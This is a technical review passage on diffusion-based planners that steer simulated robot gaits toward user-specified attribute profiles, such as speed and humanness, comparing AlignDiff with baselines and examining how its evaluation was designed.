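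That diagnosis seems right, although the search seems to have made things worse. A change of 0.11 is tiny on a scale from −20 to 20. If 18.62 was the midpoint, the upper bound was only 18.73, so even a better reward network would have had little room to make the steps visibly longer.

### AlignDiff's attribute strength model

For AlignDiff, Dong and colleagues hired 100 crowd workers and gathered 4,000 comparison labels for each of three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, the walker, and a humanoid. The workers watched pairs of clips about three seconds long and chose "left", "right" or "equal" for each attribute. The hopper had two attributes, speed and jump height. The humanoid had speed, head height and humanness, and the walker had the five listed earlier.

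A transformer takes the whole clip and one extra learned input, whose output summarizes the clip. A final layer turns this summary into a raw score for each of the $k$ attributes. The training loss is the sum of a separate Bradley-Terry loss for each attribute, so one pair of clips can raise a clip's speed score and lower its humanness score. Dong and colleagues trained three copies of the model and averaged their outputs.

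They checked the walker's model on 800 comparisons that it had not seen in training. They also asked three of the annotators to judge the same 100 pairs, and counted how often all three gave the same answer:

| | Speed | Torso height | Stride length | Leg preference | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy, 3,200 training labels | 92.5% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| Model accuracy, 800 training labels | 91.8% | 91.4% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 79.3% |
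| All three annotators agree | 84% | 77% | 81% | 79% | 72% |
| The same, without "equal" answers | 99% | 91% | 93% | 97% | 86% |

The accuracies are slightly optimistic because they are the model's best results on the test comparisons at any point in training. For most attributes, 800 labels worked about as well as 3,200. The exception was humanness, which was also the attribute on which annotators agreed least. Most of the disagreement was over whether there was any visible difference. When "equal" answers were excluded, annotators agreed 86% of the time even on humanness, which is good evidence that people can judge a quality on a shared scale even if none of them can define it.

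### Whether RBA looks only at single steps

RBA-Global's strength score is trained on comparisons between whole clips, and it adds up contributions from every state in a clip. Dong and colleagues object that RBA reduces an attribute to a "myopic, single-step" reward and ignores the trajectory as a whole, but that is too strong as a description of this score.

A sum has limitations. It doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so it can only capture a pattern over time if single states contain signs of it. For the unsteady arm, Guan and colleagues had to join five consecutive states into one input so that the network could detect the shaking. A sum also grows with the length of the clip. If a walker gets 6 points for softness in a three-second clip, it gets about 12 for walking the same way for six seconds. And some attributes aren't naturally sums, such as stride length, which Dong and colleagues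 define as the maximum distance between the feet. Their transformer can represent all of these cases directly.

The objection is more convincing against RBA-Global's second network, the reward for being close to a target. Suppose leg preference is the average of a score for each state, which is 1 when only the left leg pushes, 0 when only the right leg does, and 0.5 when both push together. If the target is 0.5, hopping on both legs should earn more than limping on either one, so a both-legs state must earn more than a left-leg or right-leg state. But an ordinary walk alternates between left-leg and right-leg states, so it must earn less than the hop even though its average is also 0.5. No reward computed from each state separately can avoid this, unless the state includes some recent history.

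The same bias is probably harmless for speed, because a user who asks for medium speed is unlikely to want a robot that alternates between sprinting and standing still. Dong and colleagues' experiments don't show how much the bias matters in practice, because every method in their main comparison used AlignDiff's whole-clip strength model, and the one with a step-by-step reward also chose its actions differently.

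### Turning raw scores into strengths between 0 and 1

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural upper or lower limit, but AlignDiff's profiles use numbers between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues explain the conversion in an appendix. They take the lowest and highest raw score for each attribute in the robot's dataset, and rescale:

$$v = \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

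This removes some of the arbitrariness in the raw scores. Adding a constant to every score does not change the result, and neither does halving every gap between scores, as uniformly noisier annotators would.

But this rescaling also ties the meaning of every number to the dataset. If the raw speed scores run from −4 to 6, a gait with a score of 1 has a strength of 0.5. Add one very fast clip with a score of 16, and the same gait's strength drops to 0.25. A user who had saved 0.5 as a favourite speed would then get a faster walk, even though neither the user nor the old clips had changed. A strength of 0.5 is also the midpoint of the score range, not half the top speed, and the scores depend on how reliably annotators could tell clips apart.

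AlignDiff counts an error of 0.1 in speed the same as an error of 0.1 in humanness, but rescaling the attributes doesn't make them equally important, and a user might notice only one of the errors.

Users can also change a strength in words. AlignDiff matches a request such as "Please run faster" to the most similar sentence in a stored list, which gives an attribute and a direction. It then replaces the attribute's current strength $v$ with $(v + 1)/2$ to increase it or $v/2$ to decrease it. Unlike RBA-Global's search, this rule doesn't use earlier answers. A user who wants a speed of 0.5 and starts at 0.9 gets 0.45, then 0.73, 0.36 and 0.68, and the speed ends up alternating between about one third and two thirds. A user who knows the right number can avoid this problem by typing it in.

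### Choosing the attributes

Guan and colleagues tried to have a network discover which qualities should get a scale, using unlabelled clips. The network grouped clips that looked alike, but it missed subtle differences and did not put the clips in a meaningful order, so there was no scale on which to ask for "more" or "less". They concluded that people have to supply the labels.

A user can't ask for an attribute that the engineers left out. AlignDiff's walker has no scale for softness or noise, so owners who want it to be quiet at night would have to approximate that with a lower speed and shorter strides, and it might still stamp.

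A list of named attributes may leave out one that matters to people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven attributes, such as helpfulness and factuality, and then rated chatbot answers. The survey didn't ask about length, yet of all the text features analysed, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same question, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Length is easy to add to the list once somebody has noticed it, but asking participants to rank the seven attributes wouldn't have revealed that it mattered.

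Chen and colleagues also wrote a formula to measure each attribute. The one for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words. On average, people who prioritised an attribute didn't reward answers more for scoring well on its formula, but they did give higher ratings to answers from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. The effect was small, at less than one point per standard deviation, and may differ for walking robots. Even so, it supports building scales from people's comparisons for qualities as vague as humanness.

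Attributes can also overlap. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) uses five named traits for a language model agent, two of which overlap completely. Autonomy is scored 1 if the agent never asks the user a question and 0 if it asks at least one, and deference is scored the opposite way. A profile with high autonomy and high deference is therefore contradictory, even though it looks like two separate wishes.

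AlignDiff has a milder version of this problem. Dong and colleagues told annotators to mark the walker down for falling, shaking or standing unsteadily when judging stride as well as humanness. A clip of a fall therefore lowers both scores, and the model may learn to associate long strides with humanness. Humanness also overlaps with leg preference, because at a humanness of 0.5 the walker moves like a person with an injured right leg. A user who asks for medium humanness and no leg preference is therefore making conflicting requests.

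Other combinations may be physically difficult or missing from the data. In one of RBA-Local's failures, the user asked for a softer gait while the walker was taking very large steps, and the system returned the same walk. A separate slider for each attribute suggests that every combination is available, and neither RBA nor AlignDiff warns the user when one isn't.

Some requests remain difficult for newer systems that take instructions in words or video. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models*, tested nine families of models that generate humanoid movement. They added constraints on qualities such as speed, amplitude and direction, or on the use of a particular body part. Body-part constraints were the hardest. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn whole-body patterns without linking words to individual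 joints. Steering scores were also consistently lower than scores for generating movement, partly because the steering score is the generation score multiplied by a number no greater than 1.

The instructions given to annotators can strongly shape a scale. For humanness, annotators had to mark down falling and shaking, so failures filled the bottom of the scale. When Dong and colleagues set the humanoid's humanness to 0.1, it collapsed and convulsed. At 0.5 it could only move on one leg, and at 0.9 it walked on two. Much of the scale therefore measures whether the robot can walk, and a user choosing between a stiff but stable gait and a relaxed, natural one may have only a small part of it to use. Asking annotators separately whether the robot stayed upright, and comparing humanness only between clips in which it did, would leave more of the scale for style.

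The top of the scale is also limited. The humanoid's dataset came from 40 policies that Dong and colleagues trained to reach various speeds and heights, not to imitate people, so a humanness of 1 is the score of the most human-looking clip those policies produced.

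## Generating behaviour that matches an attribute profile

A reward that depends on the attribute profile can be used to score any gait, but a policy has to choose the torques. In Guan and colleagues' method, only the reward takes the target attribute strengths as input, so changing them doesn't change the agent's gait until the system optimises the policy again.

Their tests avoided retraining by choosing among ready-made scripts or policies. Dong and colleagues tried this on the walker, using the policies that had produced its dataset. At each step, the program compared the action each policy would take and chose the one with the highest reward. But each policy had learned one style of movement and behaved erratically when the walker was moving in a different style, as it often is when a user asks for a change.

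A single conditioned policy takes the profile as an input alongside the state. It is trained on many profiles in advance, so when the user changes a number in the profile, the policy's actions change from the next step without any weight updates. Some newer methods still adapt by training. *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies*, for example, repeatedly updates a robot's policy to fit one user group after another.

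It is difficult for one network to represent every gait in the data. Many different gaits also match the same profile, such as "slow and human-like", and a network that outputs the average of two good gaits may make the agent fall over. Dong and colleagues therefore chose a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, because it can produce several distinct gaits for the same profile.

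### How a diffusion model makes a plan

A diffusion model learns to generate data by learning to remove noise from it. Here each piece of data is a trajectory, written as a table with one column per time step and one row for each position, speed or torque. Training starts with a recorded trajectory $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\xi_n}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \xi_n}\; \epsilon$$

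The number $\xi_n$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $n$ rises, so the table gradually turns into pure noise. The network receives the noisy table and the noise level, and predicts the added noise $\epsilon$. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and $\epsilon$.

If one entry of the table has a true value of 1.5 and a noise value of −0.5, the noisy entry at $\xi = 0.64$ is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.9. If the network correctly predicts −0.5, the program can recover the true value as (0.9 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 1.5. The network can estimate the noise well because the entries of a real trajectory constrain each other. For example, a knee cannot be bent at one moment and straight at the next.

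To generate a new trajectory, the program starts with a table of pure noise that wasn't made from any real trajectory. It predicts the noise, estimates the clean trajectory, and mixes the two again at a slightly lower noise level. In the example, moving to $\xi = 0.92$ changes the entry from 0.9 to about 0.96 × 1.5 + 0.28 × (−0.5) = 1.30. The program takes many small steps because a very noisy table could have come from many trajectories, and the network's first estimate is an average of them. As the noise falls, the estimate settles on one trajectory.

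*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) turned this procedure into a planner called Diffuser. After every denoising step, Diffuser overwrites the first column with the robot's actual state, so the plan begins where the robot is. When the plan is finished, the robot carries out its first action, observes the new state, and plans again. Diffuser generates all the time steps together, whereas older planners usually predict each step from the previous one, so small errors build up.

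Diffuser could also combine pieces of recorded behaviour. After training only on straight paths, it generated V-shaped ones by joining two straight paths where they crossed. And it could change goals without retraining, because the program can write a destination into the last column just as it writes the current state into the first. In mazes with one fixed goal, Diffuser averaged 119.5 points, against 47.0 for the better of two standard offline learning methods. When the goal changed each time, the same trained Diffuser scored 129.4, while that method, adapted to take the goal as an input, dropped to 16.9.

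The table has an entry for the destination but none for how human a walk looks, so humanness can't be set directly to 0.9. AlignDiff therefore has to train its diffusion model on what each strength of the attribute looks like.

### From strengths to tokens

AlignDiff first cuts the offline dataset for training into pieces of fixed length. The strength model, which learned from people's comparisons, then scores every piece on every attribute. The walker's 3.2 million recorded steps give about 100,000 pieces of 32 steps each, and scoring them with the model turns 4,000 human labels into a much larger labelled training set. But the annotators compared clips of 100 steps, so the model must score pieces only a third as long as those clips. Dong and colleagues advise choosing a length that captures the attributes, and used 100 steps for the hopper and the humanoid.

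The program then converts each strength into a token, a whole number that the network uses to look up a learned list of numbers called an embedding. With $V$ levels per attribute, strength $v$ on attribute number $i$ gives

$$\text{token} = \lfloor \text{clip}(v,\, 0,\, 1 - \delta) \times V \rfloor + (i - 1)\,V$$

The brackets $\lfloor\,\rfloor$ mean rounding down. Stride length is the walker's third attribute, so with 10 levels, a stride length of 0.62 gives token ⌊6.2⌋ + 2 × 10 = 26. The same strength on the first attribute, speed, would give token 6, so a token identifies both the attribute and its level. Clipping keeps the strength to at most $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. Without clipping, a stride length of exactly 1 would give token 30, which stands for the lowest level of the fourth attribute, leg preference.

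Rounding loses some precision. With 10 levels, stride lengths of 0.60 and 0.69 give the same token, so the diffusion model can't distinguish them. On the hopper, Dong and colleagues found that 50 levels worked about as well as 100, but 10 levels did noticeably worse. With more levels, the network also has more to learn from the data, because each token has its own embedding and the formula doesn't make level 62 resemble level 63. Learning this resemblance is harder for levels that appear in few recordings.

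### Strength 0 and "not requested"

The program applies the mask by multiplying each attribute's embedding by its mask entry, so the embedding of an unrequested attribute becomes all zeros. A requested strength of 0 keeps its own token and embedding.

Multiplying the strengths themselves by the mask would be simpler, but then 0 could mean either that an attribute was blank or that it was at its lowest level. Suppose training leaves speed blank half the time, and one piece in 100 is at the slowest level. Out of every 200 pieces, about 100 would have a speed input of 0 because speed was blank, and only about one because the walker was moving slowly. The network would learn to associate 0 with any speed, so a user who asked for the slowest walk would probably get an ordinary one.

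Dong and colleagues tested a version in which 0 had both meanings, and it matched requests less well. But this version also replaced the tokens and their encoder with a simpler network, so the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from giving 0 both meanings.

After masking, a small attention network combines the embeddings into a single input for the noise predictor, a transformer that can directly relate any two moments in the plan. Diffuser used convolutions, which mostly compare neighbouring moments at each denoising step. That is enough to keep a movement smooth, but stride length or a preference for one leg depends on moments further apart.

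Each training step then has five parts:

1. Draw a piece of trajectory with its strengths.
2. Draw one of 200 noise levels and add that much noise.
3. Draw a random mask, which keeps each attribute with some fixed probability.
4. Predict the noise from the noisy piece, the noise level, the strengths and the mask.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error.

The walker's five attributes allow 32 masks, so the same recording can serve as an example of "fast", of "fast with long strides", or of no request. The user can therefore specify any subset of the attributes later.

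### Guidance

A diffusion model may follow its conditions only loosely. Classifier guidance, an earlier remedy for image generators, uses a separate classifier to push each denoising step towards the requested category. Diffuser steers its plans in a similar way, with a separate network that predicts reward. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that such a classifier complicates training because it must learn from noisy data. Their alternative trains one network both with and without the condition, by randomly leaving the condition out, and then combines its two predictions. AlignDiff gets the second prediction from a mask of all zeros:

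$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x_n, v, m) - w\,\epsilon(x_n)$$

Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.4 for one entry with the profile and 0.2 without it. AlignDiff uses a guidance scale of $w = 1.5$, so the guided prediction is 2.5 × 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. The profile raises the prediction by 0.2, and guidance raises it by another 0.3.

Guidance favours plans whose behaviour strongly indicates the requested profile. If two gaits are equally common in the data, but one is twice as likely as the other to have the requested label, the model should produce them in a ratio of 2 to 1 without guidance. With $w = 1.5$ the ratio becomes roughly $2^{2.5}$, or 5.7 to 1, and with $w = 3$ it becomes 16 to 1. The plans match the request better but vary less. These ratios are approximate, partly because, as Ho and Salimans note, the difference between two learned predictions needn't correspond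 to any real classifier.

Dong and colleagues observed the same trade-off in their robots. A larger scale $w$ made the robot switch behaviour faster but could produce plans it could not carry out, while a smaller scale made it switch more slowly but plan more reliably. This makes sense because a large $w$ pushes the prediction well beyond anything the network learned to output. For example, a user who wants an instant change from running to creeping may get a plan that begins with a physically impossible step.

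Guidance scales from different papers are not always comparable. In AlignDiff's formula, $w = 0$ means the model follows the profile without extra emphasis. In the convention of *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, the model ignores the condition at a weight of 0, follows it normally at 1, and gives it extra emphasis above 1. AlignDiff's $w = 1.5$ corresponds to 2.5 on that scale.

### Choosing among candidate plans

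Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment*, report that trajectories generated with guidance can be inconsistent with their conditions. They add a training objective that strengthens the statistical link between trajectories and conditions. AlignDiff instead checks the finished plans for a match.

At each time step, AlignDiff generates several candidate plans from different random noise, all starting from the robot's current state. The strength model scores each of them, and the program calculates the distance from the target:

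$$J(\tau) = \big\| (v_{\text{targ}} - \zeta(\tau)) \circ m \big\|_2^2$$

This distance is the sum of the squared errors on the requested attributes. AlignDiff keeps the plan with the smallest distance, carries out its first step, and plans again from the new state. Dong and colleagues write in their main text that the chosen plan should "maximize" this distance. That must be a slip, since it would select the worst match, and their pseudocode takes the minimum.

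Suppose that the user asks for a speed of 0.2 and a humanness of 0.9, and that AlignDiff generates three plans:

| | Speed | Humanness | Sum of misses | Sum of squared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.029 |
| Plan B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Plan C | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.153 |

AlignDiff would carry out the first step of plan A, while taking "maximize" literally would lead to plan C. Plan B has the smallest sum of absolute misses, which is the quantity to minimise in the formal problem statement. The planner selects A because squaring the misses penalises one large miss more than two moderate ones. The difference is small here, but it shows that the planner isn't quite solving the stated problem.

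The check also depends on the strength model that labelled the training data. If that model overrates the humanness of a shuffling gait, the diffusion model will learn to generate shuffling when the user asks for humanness, and the result will pass the check. Generating more candidates doesn't help with this kind of error and may make it worse, because the plan with the best score is then more likely to be one that the strength model scores wrongly.

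Changing the target attributes partway through needs no separate mechanism. If the user lowers the speed target while the walker is running, the next set of candidates starts from a running posture and aims for the new speed. All of them may miss it at first, but each step brings the body closer to a state from which a slow walk is possible.

### Giving instructions in words

AlignDiff finds the stored sentence closest in meaning to a user's instruction, which tells it which attribute to raise or lower. It uses a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the lists by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The diffusion model receives only the new attribute strengths, not the instruction itself.

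In one demonstration, the walker started with a speed target of 0.5. The instructions "Please move faster" and "Keep increasing your speed" raised it to 0.75 and then 0.875. A third instruction, to slow down, should have halved the target to 0.4375, but Dong and colleagues list 0.3875, which may be a typing error.

The method is easy to build and inspect, but it loses much of what a sentence can express. "A little faster" and "much faster" would have the same effect if both matched a stored sentence about increasing speed. An instruction that combines two wishes would change only one attribute. The walker has no attribute for noise, so a request to walk more quietly would change some other attribute, because the method always picks the closest stored sentence. Dong and colleagues call the approach relatively simple and suggest using a large language model for more complex instructions.

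### Three simpler policies that accept a profile

Dong and colleagues compared AlignDiff with three other kinds of policy. All three take the target strengths and the mask as inputs, so they too can switch without retraining, but they differ in how they choose an action.

Conditioned imitation, which Dong and colleagues call goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, trains a small network to copy recorded actions. The network receives the current state and the profile, and outputs a bell curve over possible actions. Training raises the probability of the action that the recorded robot took in that state. A bell curve has only one peak, which is a weakness when the matching recordings contain different actions for the same state. If the robot pushes a leg forward with a torque of 0.3 in half of them and pulls it back with −0.3 in the other half, the curve centres on 0 and the most likely action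 is to apply almost no torque.

Sequence modelling also imitates, but it uses recent history too. It adapts the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts actions much as a language model predicts words. The profile comes first in the sequence, followed by the earlier states and actions, and the network predicts the next action. The history helps it continue the current gait. This could be a disadvantage just after the user changes the profile, because the history still shows the old gait, whereas in training the profile and the history always come from the same recording. AlignDiff has a milder form of this problem, because it conditions on the current state but not on earlier steps.

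Temporal-difference learning trains a policy to seek reward, not only to copy recorded behaviour. Dong and colleagues first turned the strength model into a reward for each step that depends on the profile, much as Guan and colleagues had done. A second network then learned to estimate an action's total future reward by repeatedly comparing its estimate with the reward just received plus its estimate for the next state. The policy learned to choose actions with high estimates while staying close to the recorded actions, because estimates for unfamiliar actions are often too high. This baseline shows that a reward conditioned on the profile can support switching, provided that the policy is also conditioned on the profile. However, its weakness is that it judges each step separately.

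AlignDiff matched requests better than all three alternatives, but the comparison doesn't show which part of AlignDiff caused the improvement. AlignDiff generates several plans and uses the strength model to pick one, whereas the alternatives produce a single action with no check. Its network is also much larger. Its noise predictor for the walker has 12 transformer blocks, while the sequence model has 3 layers and the imitation network has 2 hidden layers. Dong and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps and token levels, but not the number of candidate plans. Running AlignDiff with only one candidate would be the simplest way to measure how much the selection contributes.

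It is also uncertain whether diffusion models succeed because they can represent several different good actions, which is the usual explanation. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante et al., 2026) cites earlier work which found that robot datasets rarely contain such alternatives, and which attributed the models' advantage mainly to the random noise and the dense training signal. AlignDiff's data may be an exception, because they come from dozens of deliberately varied policies, and many of those policies' gaits count as correct when the mask leaves most attributes open.

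### The cost of slow sampling

Planning with a diffusion model is slow because every denoising step runs the whole network. AlignDiff trains with 200 noise levels but skips most of them when it plans, using 10 steps for the hopper and walker and 20 for the humanoid. Dong and colleagues measured the walker's time per action:

| Denoising steps | Seconds per action | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|
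| 10 | 0.286 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 11.2 |

Going from 10 steps to 5 barely affected how well the walker matched its targets, but going to 3 made the match noticeably worse. Even the fastest setting is too slow for a real walking robot, which would fall over if it had to wait for the planner as a simulator can. The annotators' videos showed 100 time steps in about three seconds, so a robot moving at that pace would need over 30 actions per second.

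*DiffuserLite* (Dong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) saves time by leaving out detail in the distant part of a plan, which is mostly wasted because the robot replans before reaching it. The planner first generates a rough outline and then fills in only the part nearest to the present. In one example, a plan of 129 time steps needs 19 points: five spaced 32 steps apart, five spaced 8 apart, and nine consecutive ones. The fastest version made 122 decisions per second, compared with 1.3 for Diffuser. Adding the same refinement to AlignDiff raised its speed from 6.9 to 45.5 decisions per second and lowered its matching score by only 3%. That would be fast enough for the walker, at least on the graphics card used in the test.

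Another way to speed up planning is to reuse the previous plan. Janner and colleagues found that Diffuser could add a little noise to its last plan and denoise it again, using a tenth of the usual number of steps with only a small loss of performance. *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea further. Its planner leaves the later parts of the plan vague and refines them with a few denoising steps as they get closer. It made decisions 11 to 24.8 times as often as planners that start afresh each time, with similar or better performance. It also replans when the robot strays too far from the plan. In a system like AlignDiff, a change of profile would probably have to trigger replanning too, because the old plan was made for the old profile.

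Much recent work replaces diffusion with flow matching. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) explains that a diffusion model learns to reverse a gradual process of adding noise, while a flow model learns the direction from noise to data. In the common version, training draws a straight line from a noise value to a data value, and the network learns the velocity along it. If the noise is −0.5 and the data value is 1.5, the velocity is 2, and one full-length step reaches the data value. Where lines from different starting points cross, the network learns an average velocity, so the path bends and a single large step may end in the wrong place.

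Sujit and colleagues tested how much this matters in six large flow-matching policies that control robots from camera images and written instructions. These policies normally take 4 to 10 steps. Using only one step, without retraining, cut the delay by a factor of 1.6 to 4.8. They also compared success rates in 36 simulated tests, which included a smaller baseline. The rates were equivalent in 23 tests, higher with more steps in 4, and higher with one step in 2. The other 7 tests were inconclusive. Using one step reduced success mainly in models with fewer than a billion parameters and on long tasks. For example, the success rate of one such model, FLOWER, dropped from 72.0% to 59.3% on a set of long tasks under altered conditions.

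AlignDiff probably would not benefit as much. Its network is far smaller than the ones that worked well, and Sujit and colleagues also found that one-step trajectories were less diverse. Lower diversity matters little for a policy that needs only one good action, but AlignDiff chooses among candidates, which is useless if they are all alike. *One-Step Flow Policy Mirror Descent* (2025) also shows theoretically that the error of a single step is bounded by the variance of what the model has to generate. A profile that specifies only speed leaves more variance than one that specifies all five attributes, so one-step generation may be least accurate for the vaguest requests.

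Other methods train a network to work in one or two steps. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) describes several, including one that compresses a slow diffusion policy into a single-step copy that runs at 62 decisions per second. *OGPO* (2026) reports 90 or more, but warns that action quality may suffer when the possible actions are complex. According to *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026), some one-step methods also require more computation during training. That could be acceptable for a system like AlignDiff, which trains once and then serves many profiles.

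These speeds also depend on the computer. *SearchDiffusion* (2026) uses diffusion models to plan how a four-legged robot searches for objects. On a computer that the robot could carry, each plan took 3.6 to 3.8 seconds, including the time to guess the unseen parts of the map. In the main trials, the models ran on a separate workstation. A slow planner is workable here because the robot moves at no more than 0.2 metres per second and can follow up to 16 planned positions before it needs a new plan. A planner that controls every torque in a gait has much less time. If it followed old plans for that long, it would react late to a stumble or a change in the profile.

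## Tests of matching, switching and coverage on simulated robots

Dong and colleagues tested in simulation how well AlignDiff followed a profile. Its slow planning did not prevent this, because a simulator can pause until the planner finishes. The results date from October 2023, with a revision in February 2024.

Dong and colleagues ran most of the tests on two versions of the system. One learned its attribute scales from the crowd workers' comparisons. The other learned them from a program that compared clips using quantities such as speed and height, read directly from the simulator. The program cannot measure humanness, so only the version with human labels has a scale for it.

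### How closely the robots matched a profile

For each matching trial, Dong and colleagues drew a starting state, a set of target strengths and a mask. They let the robot move for a fixed number of steps, then scored the result with the strength model. A trial's error is the average absolute difference between the target strengths and the scores. They plotted the share of trials whose error was below each of many thresholds, and used the area under this curve to measure matching.

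The thresholds are on a logarithmic scale. If they run from 0.01 to 1, an error of 0.1 is halfway along the scale, so a trial with that error scores 0.5. Errors of 0.03 and 0.3 score 0.76 and 0.26, and the area for these three trials is their average, 0.51. Halving an error always adds 0.15 to a trial's score, whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02, although a user would probably notice only the first improvement.

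A robot can also get a moderate score without responding to the user's requests. With the same thresholds and evenly spread targets, a robot that always moved at a strength of 0.5 would score about 0.31 to 0.36, depending on how many attributes the user requested. These figures would change with the range of thresholds, but a score near 0.3 is weak evidence of control.

| | Conditioned imitation | Sequence modelling | Temporal-difference learning | AlignDiff |
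|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, scripted labels | 0.285 | 0.573 | 0.408 | 0.628 |
| Walker, scripted labels | 0.319 | 0.333 | 0.445 | 0.621 |
| Humanoid, scripted labels | 0.252 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.327 |
| Average, scripted labels | 0.285 | 0.388 | 0.370 | 0.525 |
| Hopper, human labels | 0.305 | 0.387 | 0.300 | 0.485 |
| Walker, human labels | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.435 | 0.597 |
| Humanoid, human labels | 0.262 | 0.272 | 0.262 | 0.313 |
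| Average, human labels | 0.296 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.465 |

AlignDiff scored highest on every robot. The averages in the table slightly overstate its lead, because different baselines did well on different robots. Taking the best baseline for each robot gives an average of 0.425 with scripted labels and 0.365 with human labels, both still 0.10 below AlignDiff. On the hopper with scripted labels, AlignDiff was accurate enough for a request like "fairly fast". About 90% of its trials had an error below 0.1, and about 10% had an error below 0.02.

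The Humanoid results are much weaker. With human labels, AlignDiff led the sequence model by 0.04, with reported spreads of 0.015 and 0.029 respectively. Dong and colleagues write that AlignDiff was the only method to show any ability to follow preferences on this robot, and that the others failed to learn useful policies. AlignDiff's ability looks slight on this measure. It did somewhat better on humanness alone, scoring 0.396 against 0.320 for the best baseline.

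Guan and colleagues' way of choosing actions, from a library of ready-made policies, scored only 0.293 on the walker with scripted labels.

The area doesn't separately measure whether the robot stayed on its feet. If a user requests only a low torso, a walker can match the request by falling over. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot arms, avoids this kind of ambiguity by reporting the rates of task success and preference satisfaction separately.

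### A learned judge that also chooses the plans

The same strength model labels AlignDiff's training data, picks among its candidate plans and scores the outcome. All the baselines also learned from that model's labels, which makes the comparison fairer. But only AlignDiff uses the model before every action, so it partly optimises the measure used to evaluate it. If the model scores a shuffling gait as more humanlike than it is, AlignDiff may well choose that gait, and the trial will still record almost no error.

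The strength model matched 82% to 93% of the walker comparisons held out from training, so it is usually right about ordinary clips. It may be less accurate on AlignDiff's clips, because the planner selects them for their scores. Learned scoring models can also err consistently in one direction. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation Beyond Text-Image Alignment* (2025) found that image scorers trained on human preferences gave inappropriately low scores to detailed, attractive images.

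Using a learned judge also makes it hard to compare scripted labels with human ones. AlignDiff averaged 0.525 with scripted labels and 0.465 with human labels, and Dong and colleagues suggest that the scripted version did slightly better because a script makes no random mistakes. But each version has its own strength model and therefore its own scale. With thresholds from 0.01 to 1, if a speed error of 0.2 metres per second counts as 0.04 on one scale and 0.08 on the other, the same walk scores 0.15 higher on the first scale, which is more than the 0.06 difference between the two averages.

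The simulator provides an independent measure of physical attributes. Crowd workers' answers matched its readings for 86% of speed comparisons and 84% of torso-height comparisons, or 97% and 98% when "equal" answers were left out. So Dong and colleagues could have checked the matching results for speed and height against physical units and still captured most of what people meant by those words.

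Humanness has to be judged another way. *ROOT* (2026), a method for discovering rewards for behaviour that users specify, calculates task performance from simulator states, separately from the reward it has generated. Three outside models that interpret video then rate posture and coordination from 1 to 5. These models may have their own blind spots, and may share some, but the agent hasn't chosen its actions to raise their ratings.

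Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, use a simpler method. They write rules by hand that sort short stretches of movement into categories such as "slow" and "fast", and use these rules for both training and evaluation. The evaluation is still not independent of the training labels, but anyone can read the rules and see what a high score means. Such rules work well for speed, although they don't help with qualities that people recognise but can't define, which were the reason for collecting comparisons.

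### Asking people to put clips in order

Dong and colleagues also asked people to judge the results. For each question, they set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, recorded five seconds of movement at each level, and shuffled the three clips. Evaluators had to say which clip showed the lowest, middle and highest level. The 424 evaluators completed 2,160 questionnaires, which covered four methods, with 270 sets of clips for each pairing of method and label type.

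The strength model doesn't score the answers, so this test escapes the circle. These are the percentages that evaluators ordered correctly:

| | Conditioned imitation | Sequence modelling | Temporal-difference learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, scripted labels | 0.7 | 80.9 | 36.2 | 85.5 |
| Walker, scripted labels | 5.9 | 9.7 | 49.5 | 70.2 |
| Humanoid, scripted labels | 19.9 | 19.9 | 4.0 | 66.0 |
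| Hopper, human labels | 0.0 | 32.8 | 15.6 | 95.2 |
| Walker, human labels | 4.8 | 2.6 | 59.0 | 93.8 |
| Humanoid, human labels | 21.8 | 27.7 | 0.0 | 66.1 |

AlignDiff averaged 85.0% with human labels and 73.9% with scripted ones. Evaluators ordered 93.3% correctly on humanness for the walker and 72.9% for the humanoid.

Many of the baselines did worse than guessing, with scores of 0% to 6%. Three clips can be ordered in six ways, so guessing gets the whole order right 17% of the time and places any one clip correctly 33% of the time. Dong and colleagues don't specify which of the two their accuracy measures, but these scores are far below both.

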